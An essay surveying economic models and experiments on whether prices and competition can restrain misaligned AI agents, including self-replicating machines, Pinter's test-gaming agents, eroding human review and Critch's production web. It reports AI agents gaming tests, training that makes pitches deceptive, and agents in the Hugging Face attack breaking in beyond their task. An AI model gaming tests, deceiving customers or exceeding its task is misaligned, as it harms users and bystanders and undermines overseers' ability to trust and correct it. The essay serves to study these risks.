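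Two economic models address whether prices can still restrain AI agents. Ely and Szentes, whose model Cowen discussed in 2023, conclude that prices fail completely unless buyers understand the software perfectly. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds that prices do restrain AI agents, though a risk shared by the whole economy can undo much of the restraint. Both are general-equilibrium models, which work out every price in a small imaginary economy at once, so a change in one market affects the others.

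### Machines that make bread and more machines

In Ely and Szentes's economy, machines make both consumer goods and new machines. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but the machine's software sets the split between consumer goods and new machines. Each machine first builds a set number of new machines, copying its own software onto them, and then makes consumer goods with whatever is left.

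Suppose a town has 100 units of electricity a month. A machine that gets *e* units makes 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output, each of which can be a crate of bread or a new machine. Machines wear out after a month. The town gets the most bread with 100 machines. Each gets one unit of electricity and makes two units of output, a replacement for itself and a crate of bread. With 300 machines, each would get a third of a unit and would make just enough to replace itself, leaving no bread.

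Now suppose a copying error makes a few machines build 1.2 copies each. Bread, electricity and normal machines all cost $1. If everyone can read the software, buyers can refuse to pay for a faulty machine. An owner who plugs one in spends $1 on electricity and gets $0.80 worth of bread and 1.2 copies that nobody will buy. She loses $0.20, so she leaves it unplugged and the fault dies out. The first welfare theorem holds in this transparent economy, and the efficient outcome can survive small errors.

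It survives only if buyers pay less for the faulty machines. If all machines sold for $1, the owner would get $1.20 for the copies and $0.80 for the bread, and would break even like everyone else. She would have no reason to unplug the machine, and after 20 months it would have about 38 descendants. Faulty machines are rare at first, so too few may be traded to establish a low price. Ely and Szentes prove that prices exist that keep the efficient outcome stable, but they don't show that a market would reach them.

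If nobody can tell machines apart, they all sell for the same price and the faulty ones always spread. The only stable outcome then has 300 machines and no bread. Machines and electricity are worthless, so people have no income even though they own all of both. Putting a few normal machines back wouldn't help, because each would get a third of a unit of electricity and use it all to replace itself.

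### Why small faults spread

Real buyers are somewhere between these extremes, since they can observe how a machine performs but can't fully predict what it will do. In the model, before buying a machine's copies, they see an imperfect reading of how many it made. Ely and Szentes's main result is that the economy still ends up with no consumer goods unless the readings are perfect.

Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and small errors are more common than large ones. A normal machine makes one copy, so its reading falls between 0.9 and 1.1. Faulty machines are so rare that buyers pay full price for any reading in that range. Only a reading above 1.1 proves that something is wrong. Suppose buyers then respond as harshly as possible, by destroying all the copies that machine made.

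| Extra copies a faulty machine makes | Chance that its reading gives it away | Change in the number of such machines each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.095% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.495% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |
| 10% | 50% | −45% |

Buyers quickly eliminate large faults, but small ones spread because a fault's growth advantage shrinks in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks with the square of its size. A 1% fault has a tenth of the growth advantage of a 10% fault, but only a hundredth of the chance of detection. If a fault is small enough, its advantage is always larger than the penalty.

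In symbols, a machine that makes *h* copies leaves on average at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

surviving copies, where *a* is the largest possible reading error and *G*(*x*) is the chance that the error is below *x*. For a normal machine this equals 1. As *h* rises above 1, it starts to change at the rate 1 − *g*(*a*), where *g*(*a*) measures how common errors of the largest size are. Ely and Szentes assume that errors become vanishingly rare towards that limit. So *g*(*a*) is zero, and a machine that makes slightly more copies of itself leaves more descendants.

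Better readings slow this process but don't stop it. In the example, the fastest-spreading fault doubles its numbers in about 140 generations. If readings were ten times as accurate, doubling would take about 14,000 generations, or more than 1,100 years at one generation a month. The theorem describes where the economy can settle but not how long it takes to get there, which matters in practice.

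### What the collapse depends on

The result depends on the kind of error buyers make. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, they would detect a 1% fault 5% of the time, and the number of machines with that fault would fall by about 4% a generation. Buyers who punished every fault they detected could then contain even the smallest faults. The claim that any imperfection leads to collapse therefore holds only if buyers detect small faults too rarely to offset the gain from them. Whether they do depends on inspection methods, and the model assumes the answer.

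The model also leaves people few ways to respond. They can set prices, cut off electricity or destroy machines, but they can't edit the software or choose which version goes into a new machine. Companies today do both. In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. An owner who compares AI managers and installs the best one in ten more shops is breeding them more than letting them evolve, though she can still breed in a fault she doesn't notice. The assumption that people lack this control becomes more realistic as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Ely and Szentes cite the use of AI to train AI as a present-day example.

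The model also covers only outcomes with a single type of machine, so it leaves out economies where different types persist together. If faulty machines became common, buyers would have good reason to distrust high readings and pay less for them, which might halt the spread before the bread ran out.

Other assumptions favor people. The model assumes that machines never resist being unplugged and that their software can't react to prices or hide a fault during an inspection. Ely and Szentes expect that more sophisticated software would only find more ways to spread.

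These results come from their January 2024 draft. Pinter cites a revision dated 10 December 2025 and describes it as a model of "self-propagating software under natural selection", so the central idea remains, though details of the proof may have changed.

### An agent that games its tests

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, wrote his paper in a personal capacity. The agents in the paper divert part of a firm's computing capacity from the work its owner wants to an unauthorised task, but they don't reproduce. In his main example, a software firm's agent uses computing power to pass performance tests without building what the firm needs.

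Events happen in this order:

1. The agent divides the firm's capacity between useful work and the unauthorised task. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control the split.
2. The owner hires people to work with the useful part, at a wage that depends on how many workers all firms want.
3. A loss may hit the whole economy and destroy part of everyone's income. The more capacity agents have diverted in total, the likelier this is.

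The agent cares about the firm's profit but also about its score on the unauthorised task. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. The agent stops diverting when

*m* × (profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

Here *b* is the capacity it has diverted, *ψ* is how much it values the score, and *b*₀ sets how quickly the score's appeal fades. The share of income that people can expect to keep after the common loss is *m*. The right side is the gain in score from diverting one more unit.

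Prices restrain the agent through the left side of the equation. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful computing for people to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful capacity more profitable, which gives agents that care about profit more reason to stop diverting. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, if agents diverted half of all capacity, output and wages would fall by 13%, and the value of one more unit of useful capacity would rise by 74%. That value would rise by 59% even if wages did not change, so most of the increase comes from scarcity within each firm rather than from lower wages.

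Ely and Szentes's prices work only if buyers can identify a bad machine, while Pinter's prices work even if nobody knows what a particular agent is doing, because the agent itself responds to them. But an agent that did not care about profit would not respond. Workers also bear much of the cost of restraining agents this way, through lower wages.

### Three outcomes from the same starting point

The risk of a common loss weakens this discipline. A loss reduces the income from useful work but doesn't change the agent's score. For example, a coding agent can get credit for passing a test today even if a disaster wipes out the firm's sales next year. As agents divert more in total, a loss becomes more likely, which makes useful work worth less to every agent and leads each to divert more.

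In an illustration with deliberately strong risk, Pinter finds three levels of diversion at which agents' expectations come true. If the economy would produce 100 with no diversion, his parameters give these results:

| Share of capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss | Income people can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3% | 14% | 99 | 86 |
| About 35% | 83% | 92 | 16 |
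| About 87% | 99% | 66 | 1.5 |

The firms, technology and agents are the same in each row. If every agent expects the others to divert 3%, useful work still pays and each diverts 3%. If every agent expects 87%, a loss is nearly certain, useful work earns almost nothing that will last, and each diverts 87%. The middle outcome, 35%, is a tipping point. If agents keep revising their expectations to match what has just happened, an economy slightly below 35% drifts towards 3%, and one slightly above it drifts towards 87%. Pinter's model doesn't specify how expectations would change in practice.

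Small changes in agents' aims can have large effects near these points. In the example, *ψ*, which measures how much agents value their scores, is 0.023. Below about 0.017, agents divert nothing, so an agent can have a misaligned aim and never act on it. Above about 0.027, only the worst outcome is left. An increase in *ψ* of less than a fifth could therefore take an economy from slight diversion to near-total loss, and the slight diversion might give little warning.

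The feedback occurs only if the common loss affects agents less than people. If the loss reduced an agent's score by the same proportion as it reduced profits, the feedback would disappear, although the loss would still hurt people. Rewarding agents only after an owner has had time to see the consequences of their work might expose them to more of the loss.

### Too much capacity and too little checking

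An owner deciding how much AI capacity to install treats wages and the risk of a common loss as fixed, which is reasonable for one small firm. But when all firms expand, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than each owner expected. The extra diversion also makes a common loss likelier. Pinter calls these effects a gap between the private and the social return. In one example, firms install one unit of capacity although 0.86 would be best for people, because the last unit takes away 0.200 in his measure of welfare and adds only 0.141. Customers can't correct this externality by switching firms.

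The conclusion can reverse when industries depend on each other. Pinter imagines one industry making software and another making the devices that run it. Software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%. Giving device makers more capacity produces more devices, which makes software scarcer and raises its price. The software agents then return to useful work, and total diversion falls. In this example, a charge on computing capacity makes people better off if it applies to the software industry but worse off if it applies to the device industry. If customers could easily replace software with devices, the software price would rise less and the advantage would vanish. A government would need detailed figures to set the right charge for each industry, and nobody has them. A uniform charge still does more good than harm in the example.

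Owners can also pay to check on their agents, for instance with hidden tests that are harder to game. A firm that does this alone gets more useful work, but when every firm does it, production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and partly cancels the gain. Firms would spend slightly too much on checking if there were no common risk, but with that risk, whether more checking helps depends on which effect is larger. Pinter finds a clearer benefit from moving a little money from new capacity to checking, which makes people better off, at least when risk feedback isn't strong enough to amplify itself. Useful output stays about the same, agents divert less, and a common loss becomes less likely.

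### Parameter values from AI models

To judge which outcome is realistic, Pinter asked four AI models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to estimate how strongly agents value their scores, how likely diversion is to cause a common loss, and how much income would remain after such a loss. Each model gave three assessments of an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms over a year.

Their central answers are reassuring. In the model, all 12 lead to a single outcome, in which agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity and the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. Risk feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

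These figures deserve very little weight. The AI models had no measurements of diversion, and they were estimating the faults of systems like themselves. The 12 answers also aren't independent, since they came from four models that probably learned from much of the same text. Pinter could not verify the exact model versions or settings. He also points out that low diversion is largely an input, because the AI models supplied the amount that agents would divert without a common risk and the calculation only added the effect of that risk.

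The less likely answers are more alarming. In two of the 36 scenarios that the AI models proposed, the chance of a common loss is about 68% and 83%. One model's range of answers was also wide enough to allow three outcomes, although the model didn't propose that combination itself. The central answers differ greatly from Pinter's three-outcome illustration, and neither set of figures comes from observation. In the illustration, diverting 10% of capacity creates a 39% chance of losing 99% of income. In the central answers, it creates a 0.5% to 2.5% chance of losing 10% to 20%.

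The low figures also assume many small agents acting separately. Pinter considers a common controller, one AI provider that directs capacity for many firms and is large enough to affect wages. It has an extra reason to divert, because diversion lowers the wages its clients pay. But it also has a reason to hold back, because it bears more of the common risk.

Which reason is stronger depends on the figures. In one of the Claude assessments, agents acting separately divert 2% of capacity. Pinter's formula, with the constants he used for the survey, implies that diversion would rise to about 5% if ten equal controllers ran all the firms, 10% with four and 45% with one. In the three-outcome illustration, where the risk is far greater, a single controller would divert nothing. A market with a few AI suppliers could therefore be much less disciplined than the survey suggests, but a monopoly could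 avoid the outcome that looks worst under competition.

### Why the models disagree

Ely and Szentes predict collapse because diversion compounds. A machine that makes 1% too many copies passes the fault on to all of them, and over enough generations the faulty type replaces the rest. In Pinter's main model, diverted capacity earns a score and is then used up, and the agents' aims never change. Selection does change the aims in Ely and Szentes's model, as it does in a related one by the economist Chassang.

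Pinter also assumes that firms can't produce anything without useful AI work, so the last unit of that work is always too valuable for agents to divert. This makes total collapse impossible, but a fall to 1.5% of normal income would also be a catastrophe. The harm in his model is small only if agents care mostly about profit and common losses are mild.

The two accounts could be true at different times. Pinter's seems to fit the present better, because people choose which AI systems to install, and an agent that games a test doesn't produce more agents like itself by doing so. It would fit less well if AI systems designed, selected and deployed most of their successors. Pinter cites the agents that broke into Hugging Face as an example of harm spreading beyond one firm. They seem to have been trying to understand how their test was scored, which is more like the unauthorised task he describes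 than like self-copying.

Evidence could help distinguish the accounts. Pinter suggests measuring how much capacity agents divert and how their choices respond to firms' reward rules and market prices. If agents diverted less when useful computing became more valuable, that would support his view that prices restrain them. Testing Ely and Szentes's account requires tracking an AI system across generations to see whether versions that put slightly more effort into promoting or building their own kind become more widespread than versions that don't.

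Inspectors could also test how well they detect small faults by hiding faulty agents among normal ones, some wasting 1% of a firm's computing budget, some 2% and some 4%, and counting how many of each they find. If they found the 4% agents about 16 times as often as the 1% agents, the chance of detection would be proportional to the square of the fault's size, as in Ely and Szentes's model, and the smallest faults could spread. If they found them about four times as often, buyers might be able to contain faults of every size, as long as the chance of detection exceeded the fault's growth advantage.

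Transparency could change the result in both models. In Ely and Szentes's model, it lets buyers offer less for a bad machine, and in Pinter's, it makes gaming a test less rewarding. An owner could also use it to write the kind of contract Cowen proposed on Marginal Revolution, since paying an agent for useful work requires knowing how much useful work it did.

### When AI systems do the buying

Neither model covers whether the prices of ordinary goods would still reflect what people want if AI systems did the shopping. *An Economy of AI Agents* explains how they might not. An AI system that misjudges its user's tastes buys the wrong groceries, but if many systems misjudge tastes in the same way, prices change too, and producers respond to wants that nobody has. Suppose 1,000 households each want one rye loaf a week. If half their assistants buy one too many and half buy none, bakers still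 sell 1,000 loaves. If every assistant buys one too many, bakers sell 2,000 and respond by baking more rye.

The chapter argues that prices remain informative if markets are large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Collina, Goel and colleagues reach a hopeful result under a similar condition in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025). If many developers try to build a well-aligned system and each misses in its own random way, the average of their systems will be close to what people want. The number of systems needed grows only slowly with the number of choices they face. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the systems share, and systems built on a few suppliers' models probably share many.

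More price information doesn't always help. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates an online marketplace where AI sellers undercut each other until prices fell below cost and many went bankrupt. When the sellers could see more of their rivals' prices, they cut their own more aggressively and the market collapsed faster. In another simulation, a single operator used many false identities to flood a market with misleading listings. Buyers there needed better information about sellers' identities and the condition of the goods. Agents designed to be sceptical could detect the linked identities and reject their listings, and further training made agents in both markets regulate themselves.

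## Does competition reward faithful service or less human oversight?

An owner who can't read an AI manager's software can still pay people to check its work. At an AI-run bakery, a reviewer could approve every supplier contract before the AI manager signs it. But reviewers cost money every year, and a rival without them can sell bread for less. Competition might favour the firms whose AI managers serve people best, or those that spend least on checking.

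### When human review pays

Suppose human review costs a food company 4% of its revenue. Without review, the AI manager has a 2% chance each year of causing harm worth three years' revenue, perhaps by buying contaminated flour. Review cuts that chance to 0.5%, so on average it prevents harm worth 4.5% of revenue a year (1.5% of 300%). That is more than review costs, so society gains if the company keeps it.

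The company, however, counts only the harm it has to pay for. If half the harm falls on other people, review saves the company 2.25% of revenue and costs 4%, so a company that cares only about profit drops it. If the company bears all the harm, review saves it 4.5% and stays. In symbols, review pays if

*c* < *s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H*

where *c* is the yearly cost of review, *s* is the share of the harm that the firm bears, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of harm without and with review, and *H* is the size of the harm. In this example, the company has to bear at least 89% of the harm before review pays.

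Strict liability laws may not give firms enough reason to keep human reviewers, because a firm can't pay out more than it owns. If a firm with assets worth one year's revenue causes harm equal to three years' revenue, a court can collect only a third of the harm, and review saves the firm just 1.5% of revenue. Compulsory insurance might work better. An insurer covering the whole harm would have to charge at least 6% of revenue without review and 1.5% with it, and the difference would be enough to pay for the reviewers.

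Rare harms also make careless firms look good. A company without review has an 82% chance of avoiding an accident for ten years, and it saves 40% of a year's revenue over that time. So even if every firm bears the full harm and review is the better bet, about eight in ten of the firms that drop it will seem to have made the right choice. In Alchian's account of market selection, other firms copy whatever the successful ones have in common, which here would include the lack of reviewers.

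### Why checking becomes the expensive part

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human review is unstable because AI labour expands with computing power, while people are slow to acquire the experience that checking requires. Suppose a reviewer earns $30 an hour and checks ten decisions an hour, so each check costs $3. If the AI system's cost per decision falls from $3 to three cents, review rises from half the total cost of a checked decision to 99%.

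Cheaper AI lets firms automate many small decisions that aren't worth checking, though it doesn't make a check less useful. If a check lowers the chance of losing an order's full value by 1.5 percentage points, it is worth $15 on a $1,000 order and 75 cents on a $50 order. A firm that pays $3 a check will review the first order and approve the second without review. The paper calls this the economic blind spot. It adds that firms that automate junior work also remove the training that produces expert reviewers, and that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes as the AI systems they check, as Claudius and its AI "chief executive" did.

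Some of the checking may move elsewhere. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that someone still has to decide beforehand what an agent may do, keep records while it works, inspect the result and deal with complaints. The agent may summarize a long job in a few lines and leave out the step that mattered. The paper recommends concentrating human attention where an action is hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where the action affects people other than the agent's user. A profit-seeking firm already has reason to check the first two kinds of action, but much less reason to check the third, because *s* is small.

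Pressure to reduce oversight can arise without competition. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes a similar argument about policing, where forces have no rivals to undercut them. An officer can sensibly oversee a narrow tool by judging whether its output fits the wider situation. But if a general-purpose system does the officer's analysis, checking it properly means redoing much of that analysis. The paper concludes that agencies get the promised savings only to the extent that they relax oversight.

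These arguments are about incentives and don't measure how much checking firms have actually given up. The AI-run shops of 2025 and 2026 had a lot of human supervision, but a research lab paid for it.

### Production that slips from human control

Pessimists think that the pressure to drop review will eventually put most of the economy outside human control. Hendrycks, whose 2023 argument prompted Cowen's reply, argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ, some survive and multiply more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he predicts that competition "incentivizes humans to relinquish control", because companies and governments will adopt whichever agents best help them beat their rivals. He expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking,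 with weak moral constraints.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual failure in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure, so it is easier to train a system to persuade a customer to buy something than to help him work out what he needs. In his scenario, as AI systems do more of the work, firms get better at raising sales and satisfaction scores, but these measures reflect what people want less and less. Some people notice, but the systems are too complicated to fix easily, and anyone who stops using them falls behind. Christiano also worried that some systems would come to seek influence and would behave well only while that helped them get it.

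Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, applied this kind of story to companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his example, competing firms buy software that advises managers, and the software gradually replaces managers at every level, including chief executives. Firms that still wait for people to decide make deals more slowly and fall behind. The automated firms in materials, construction and utilities start trading mostly with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web. For years people enjoy cheap goods, and even the companies' own directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

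No company in this story sets out to harm anyone. Critch thought fixing one company would not help much, because its rivals would take its place.

How likely this is depends partly on whether human control slows a firm's growth for one year or every year. Suppose two firms reinvest their profits, and one grows by 20% a year while the other, which pays for oversight, grows by 16%. After 20 years the second firm is half the size of the first. But if the second firm gives up only one year's growth to make its AI manager trustworthy, then grows as fast as its rival, it stays at 83% of the rival's size. Many careful firms could survive that. Critch's story depends on a recurring cost, and on customers, courts and regulators doing little while it is still easy to act.

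### Breeding AI managers

Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions also hold for farm animals and pets. Breeders select dogs for meekness and obedience, and often kill aggressive ones or stop them from breeding. The dogs compete to breed under strong selection, yet this doesn't make them selfish. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich classify today's systems as domesticated. A system would go "feral" if it began copying itself without human supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that selection among such systems would be very dangerous.

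They also offer two cases in which competing companies made a risky technology safer. Airlines had to persuade passengers that flying was safe, and an airline that neglected safety could lose its business. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

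But regulators and courts were heavily involved in both industries, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. An airline crash is also public and harms the airline's own customers, so in the review calculation, airlines bear a large share of the harm they cause. A firm whose AI manager quietly harms strangers is more like the New York garages that passed polluting cars.

They discuss two other ways AI differs from these technologies. It can fail in far more ways than a reactor, so rules aimed at known faults will miss some. Its workings are also opaque, even to its builders. On opacity, they reply that breeders understood little about heredity for most of history and still got the animals they wanted, but concede that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when it produced poisonous potatoes.

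Breeding doesn't guarantee safety either. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and Boudry and Friederich stress that an army could breed lethal AI systems while fully controlling their reproduction. Ordinary owners could create a similar problem, since they would probably pay more for an AI manager that needs little supervision. A manager might need little supervision either because it is trustworthy or because its faults are hard to see. If the harm falls on outsiders, the two kinds could look the same in the firm's accounts, and owners would breed from both.

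Boudry restated the case in a 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He was responding to a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who warned that AI systems able to evolve could become dangerous long before they matched human intelligence. Like Boudry, they distinguish between breeder scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry seems to agree with them about what would be dangerous, but he thinks ecosystem scenarios are further away than they suggest.

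### What a market charges for

Researchers have begun to test some of these claims in small simulated markets. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI agents answer hard arithmetic questions, such as finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent replaced it. The new agent's instructions were a randomly reworded version of those used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

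One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fine for wrong answers but charged agents one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote. Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents these rules, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan around the rules. A third group had no payments and lost two agents at random each round. The researchers ran each version ten times for 25 rounds.

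| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The market that charged for tokens ended up with agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. Their instructions were to answer fast and show no working, and one agent was described as "a silent calculator". Agents that saved tokens made more mistakes because the model needs to write out its working to get the sum right. In eight of the ten runs in this market, every final agent descended from a single founder. Without payments, accuracy seemed to drift upwards, though not by a statistically significant amount, so rewording the instructions probably didn't in itself cause the drop.

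Writing out the working is much like human review in a firm. It adds a cost to every job and prevents errors that may or may not cost the firm anything. In the final averages, the careful agents used 283 more tokens per answer and were right 84 percentage points more often. This suggests that if a market charged one unit per token and also penalized errors, the careful agents would do better only if each error cost more than about 337 units on average (283 divided by 0.84). With a fine of 500, buyers would have to catch about two errors in three for the careful agents to come out ahead.

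Buyers can check arithmetic much more easily than legal advice or a building's wiring. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that charges for both, used only one model and one kind of task, and did not include customers who could leave. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection can ruin a quality nobody pays for, but weak evidence of how often this would happen in real markets.

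### Training AI to win customers

In another experiment, customers chose between sellers but could not find out later whether a seller had lied. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. A model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches. Another also taught it to predict what the customers had thought of the pitches. El and Zou then tested the models on new products and used a stronger model to look for claims that the product description didn't support.

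| Model and training | Pitches that misrepresented the product, before | After | Relative rise | Change in share of contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57% | +0.08 points |
| Qwen, pitches and customers' thoughts | 0.91% | 1.27% | 40% | +0.52 points |
| Llama, winning pitches | 2.28% | 2.41% | 6% | +6.26 points |
| Llama, pitches and customers' thoughts | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14% | +5.93 points |

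Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model called a watch case soft silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. But the absolute changes are small. If each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's 57% rise means about 15 misleading pitches instead of nine, a gap that chance could easily produce.

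The table also gives little evidence that misrepresentation won the customers. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most, but its sales hardly changed. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 6%. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches, people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. Only about one in 40 of its pitches misrepresented a product, so most of its appeal must have come from something else.

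El and Zou found larger changes in other tasks. When they trained the models to win approval on social media, the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. Disinformation in election messages rose for both models, from 5.7% to as much as 7.2% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. Training for approval made the models less honest in most cases.

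Agents can also become more deceptive by revising their own strategies. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 scenarios, reflected on why they had won or lost, and revised their approach. Their bids became more misleading, and some agents justified or played down their own dishonesty. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents won more contracts by overstating what they could do. As with the bakers' poor flour, overstating works only while buyers can't tell, and a client who hires the same contractor every month would probably find out.

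### Farms that share their beer

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tested whether AI agents could keep each other honest without human supervision. It simulated 100 farms, each run by an AI agent with a short list of written principles. Half grew barley and half grew hops. In every round, each farm met a farm of the other kind, read its principles and decided whether to trade. If both agreed, they brewed beer. Each farm then chose how much of its beer to give to people and how much to spend on expansion.

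In each round, 40 farms closed and new ones replaced them. Farms that spent more on expansion were more likely to take over the new ones, which inherited their principles. A farm that gave half its beer to people therefore expanded half as fast as a farm that gave nothing. The same pressure exists in Ely and Szentes's economy, where machines that make more machines crowd out machines that make bread. The agents also revised their principles after every round, and the software sometimes replaced one at random.

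Chassang compared four sets of starting principles, with ten runs of 100 rounds each:

- *Altruists* gave people at least half their beer and traded with anyone.
- *Enforcers* did the same but refused to trade with farms that did not promise people at least 40%.
- *Norm enforcers* also refused to trade with farms that weren't selective about their own partners.
- *Pragmatic enforcers* followed the norm enforcers' rules while the average farm was generous. When it wasn't, they relaxed their trading rules, and they gave people only 30% when their partner had made no promise to share.

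| Starting principles | Share of beer that went to people | Total beer for people | Total beer brewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Enforcers | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Norm enforcers | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic enforcers | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Sharing declined over time in all four versions. Under the first three sets of principles, people received about 6% of the beer in the last 20 rounds. The agents weakened their promises, added conditions to them or replaced them with notes about which seeds grew best, but they rarely became openly selfish.

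Chassang's mathematics shows why selfish farms displace norm enforcers, even though a lone selfish farm finds nobody to trade with. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer and selfish farms trade only with each other. If a share *u* of the farms is selfish, each selfish farm expands in proportion to *u*, and each enforcer in proportion to ½(1 − *u*). The two rates are equal when *u* is one third. Selfish farms therefore take over if random changes make more than a third of the farms selfish, whereas enforcers need more than two thirds of the farms to take over. If these changes are rare and equally likely in either direction, a population of ten farms would consist of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

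Pragmatic enforcers do better because they stop giving when they are losing. In the theory, with the same numbers, they trade with everyone until they make up at least half of the farms and share nothing until they make up at least two thirds, so selfish farms never grow faster than they do. The population then spends at least half its time in a state where everyone shares. Throughout the simulation, they gave people more than the other farms did, but their generosity also declined. Chassang suggests this is because there are many more ways for a principle to erode than to reappear.

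A drawback of the pragmatic rule is that agents following it serve people less when other agents do. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy had a similar clause about rivals' safeguards. Such a rule can preserve a principle through a bad period, but it can also help cause one if every agent waits for the others to behave better.

The model also leaves out the optimists' main mechanism, because the people in it don't buy the beer and so can't switch to another seller. It further assumes that agents can read each other's principles, which would be hard to arrange in practice. Chassang notes that a company can publish the principles it gives its AI system, but outsiders would struggle to verify that the system applies them to every decision.

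The attack on Hugging Face shows traces of this drift, though Chassang points out that the agents did not copy themselves. They spread ideas through their message board, including one agent's mistaken belief about how the test was scored. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned that "peers doing it. We should continue." Another called it unethical and refused. Chassang also compares weak safeguards to antibiotic doses that are too small to kill bacteria and so favour resistant strains. By that analogy, a firm that keeps only token review may be teaching its agents how to get past it.

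### A village with two genies

People might still choose careful agents for themselves if they learned enough about the alternatives. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) models this choice using a village with two wish-granting genies, representing two kinds of AI agent. One genie does whatever leaves a villager feeling satisfied, whether or not it granted the wish. The other weighs the harm to everyone and sometimes refuses or changes a wish. Villagers at first overrate the pleasing genie and underrate the careful one, but they can recognize a badly granted wish in hindsight and talk to one another.

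Suppose the careful genie gives a villager one point less of private benefit, and the average villager values the harm it avoids at five points. Villagers who don't yet see the genies accurately underrate the careful one by three points and overrate the other by three. If the share of villagers who see them accurately equals *X*, the share who already use the careful genie, its average perceived advantage is

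5 − 1 − 3(1 − *X*) − 3(1 − *X*) = 6*X* − 2

In Lewis-Sandy's model, the careful genie seems better and keeps gaining users only when more than a third of the village uses it. Otherwise, the village drifts back to the pleasing genie. Villagers compare genies at random and sometimes switch to the one that seems worse, so chance can carry the village past that threshold. This takes longer in a larger village, which may use up its limited resources first. The careful genie therefore wins only if few enough people make independent comparisons.

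This is a theoretical model without data, and its assumptions favor the careful agent. In the example, villagers value avoiding harm at five points, though much of that harm falls on others. If they cared only about their own wishes, as the drivers who wanted false emissions passes did, the careful genie would seem worse even to a villager who understood both genies perfectly. The model also assumes that people find out about harm and remember it, which is harder when the harm is slow or the victims live elsewhere.

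Lewis-Sandy argues that the village can still be harmed after the careful genie wins. Once that genie dominates, the village does not switch back, so the outcome depends on how well the genie's measure of harm matches the villagers' own values. If the match is poor, the village is stuck with a genie that makes it worse off. Even if the match is good, the genie can allow harm that appears only after the period it considers. With no rival genie for comparison, the villagers would have to check its judgement themselves, at their own expense.

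## What happens if people hold a shrinking share of spending?

Markets respond to purchasing power, so customers can discipline a firm only by withholding enough money to matter to its business. This becomes harder for people if AI systems and the firms they run do most of the buying.

### A power station with two kinds of customer

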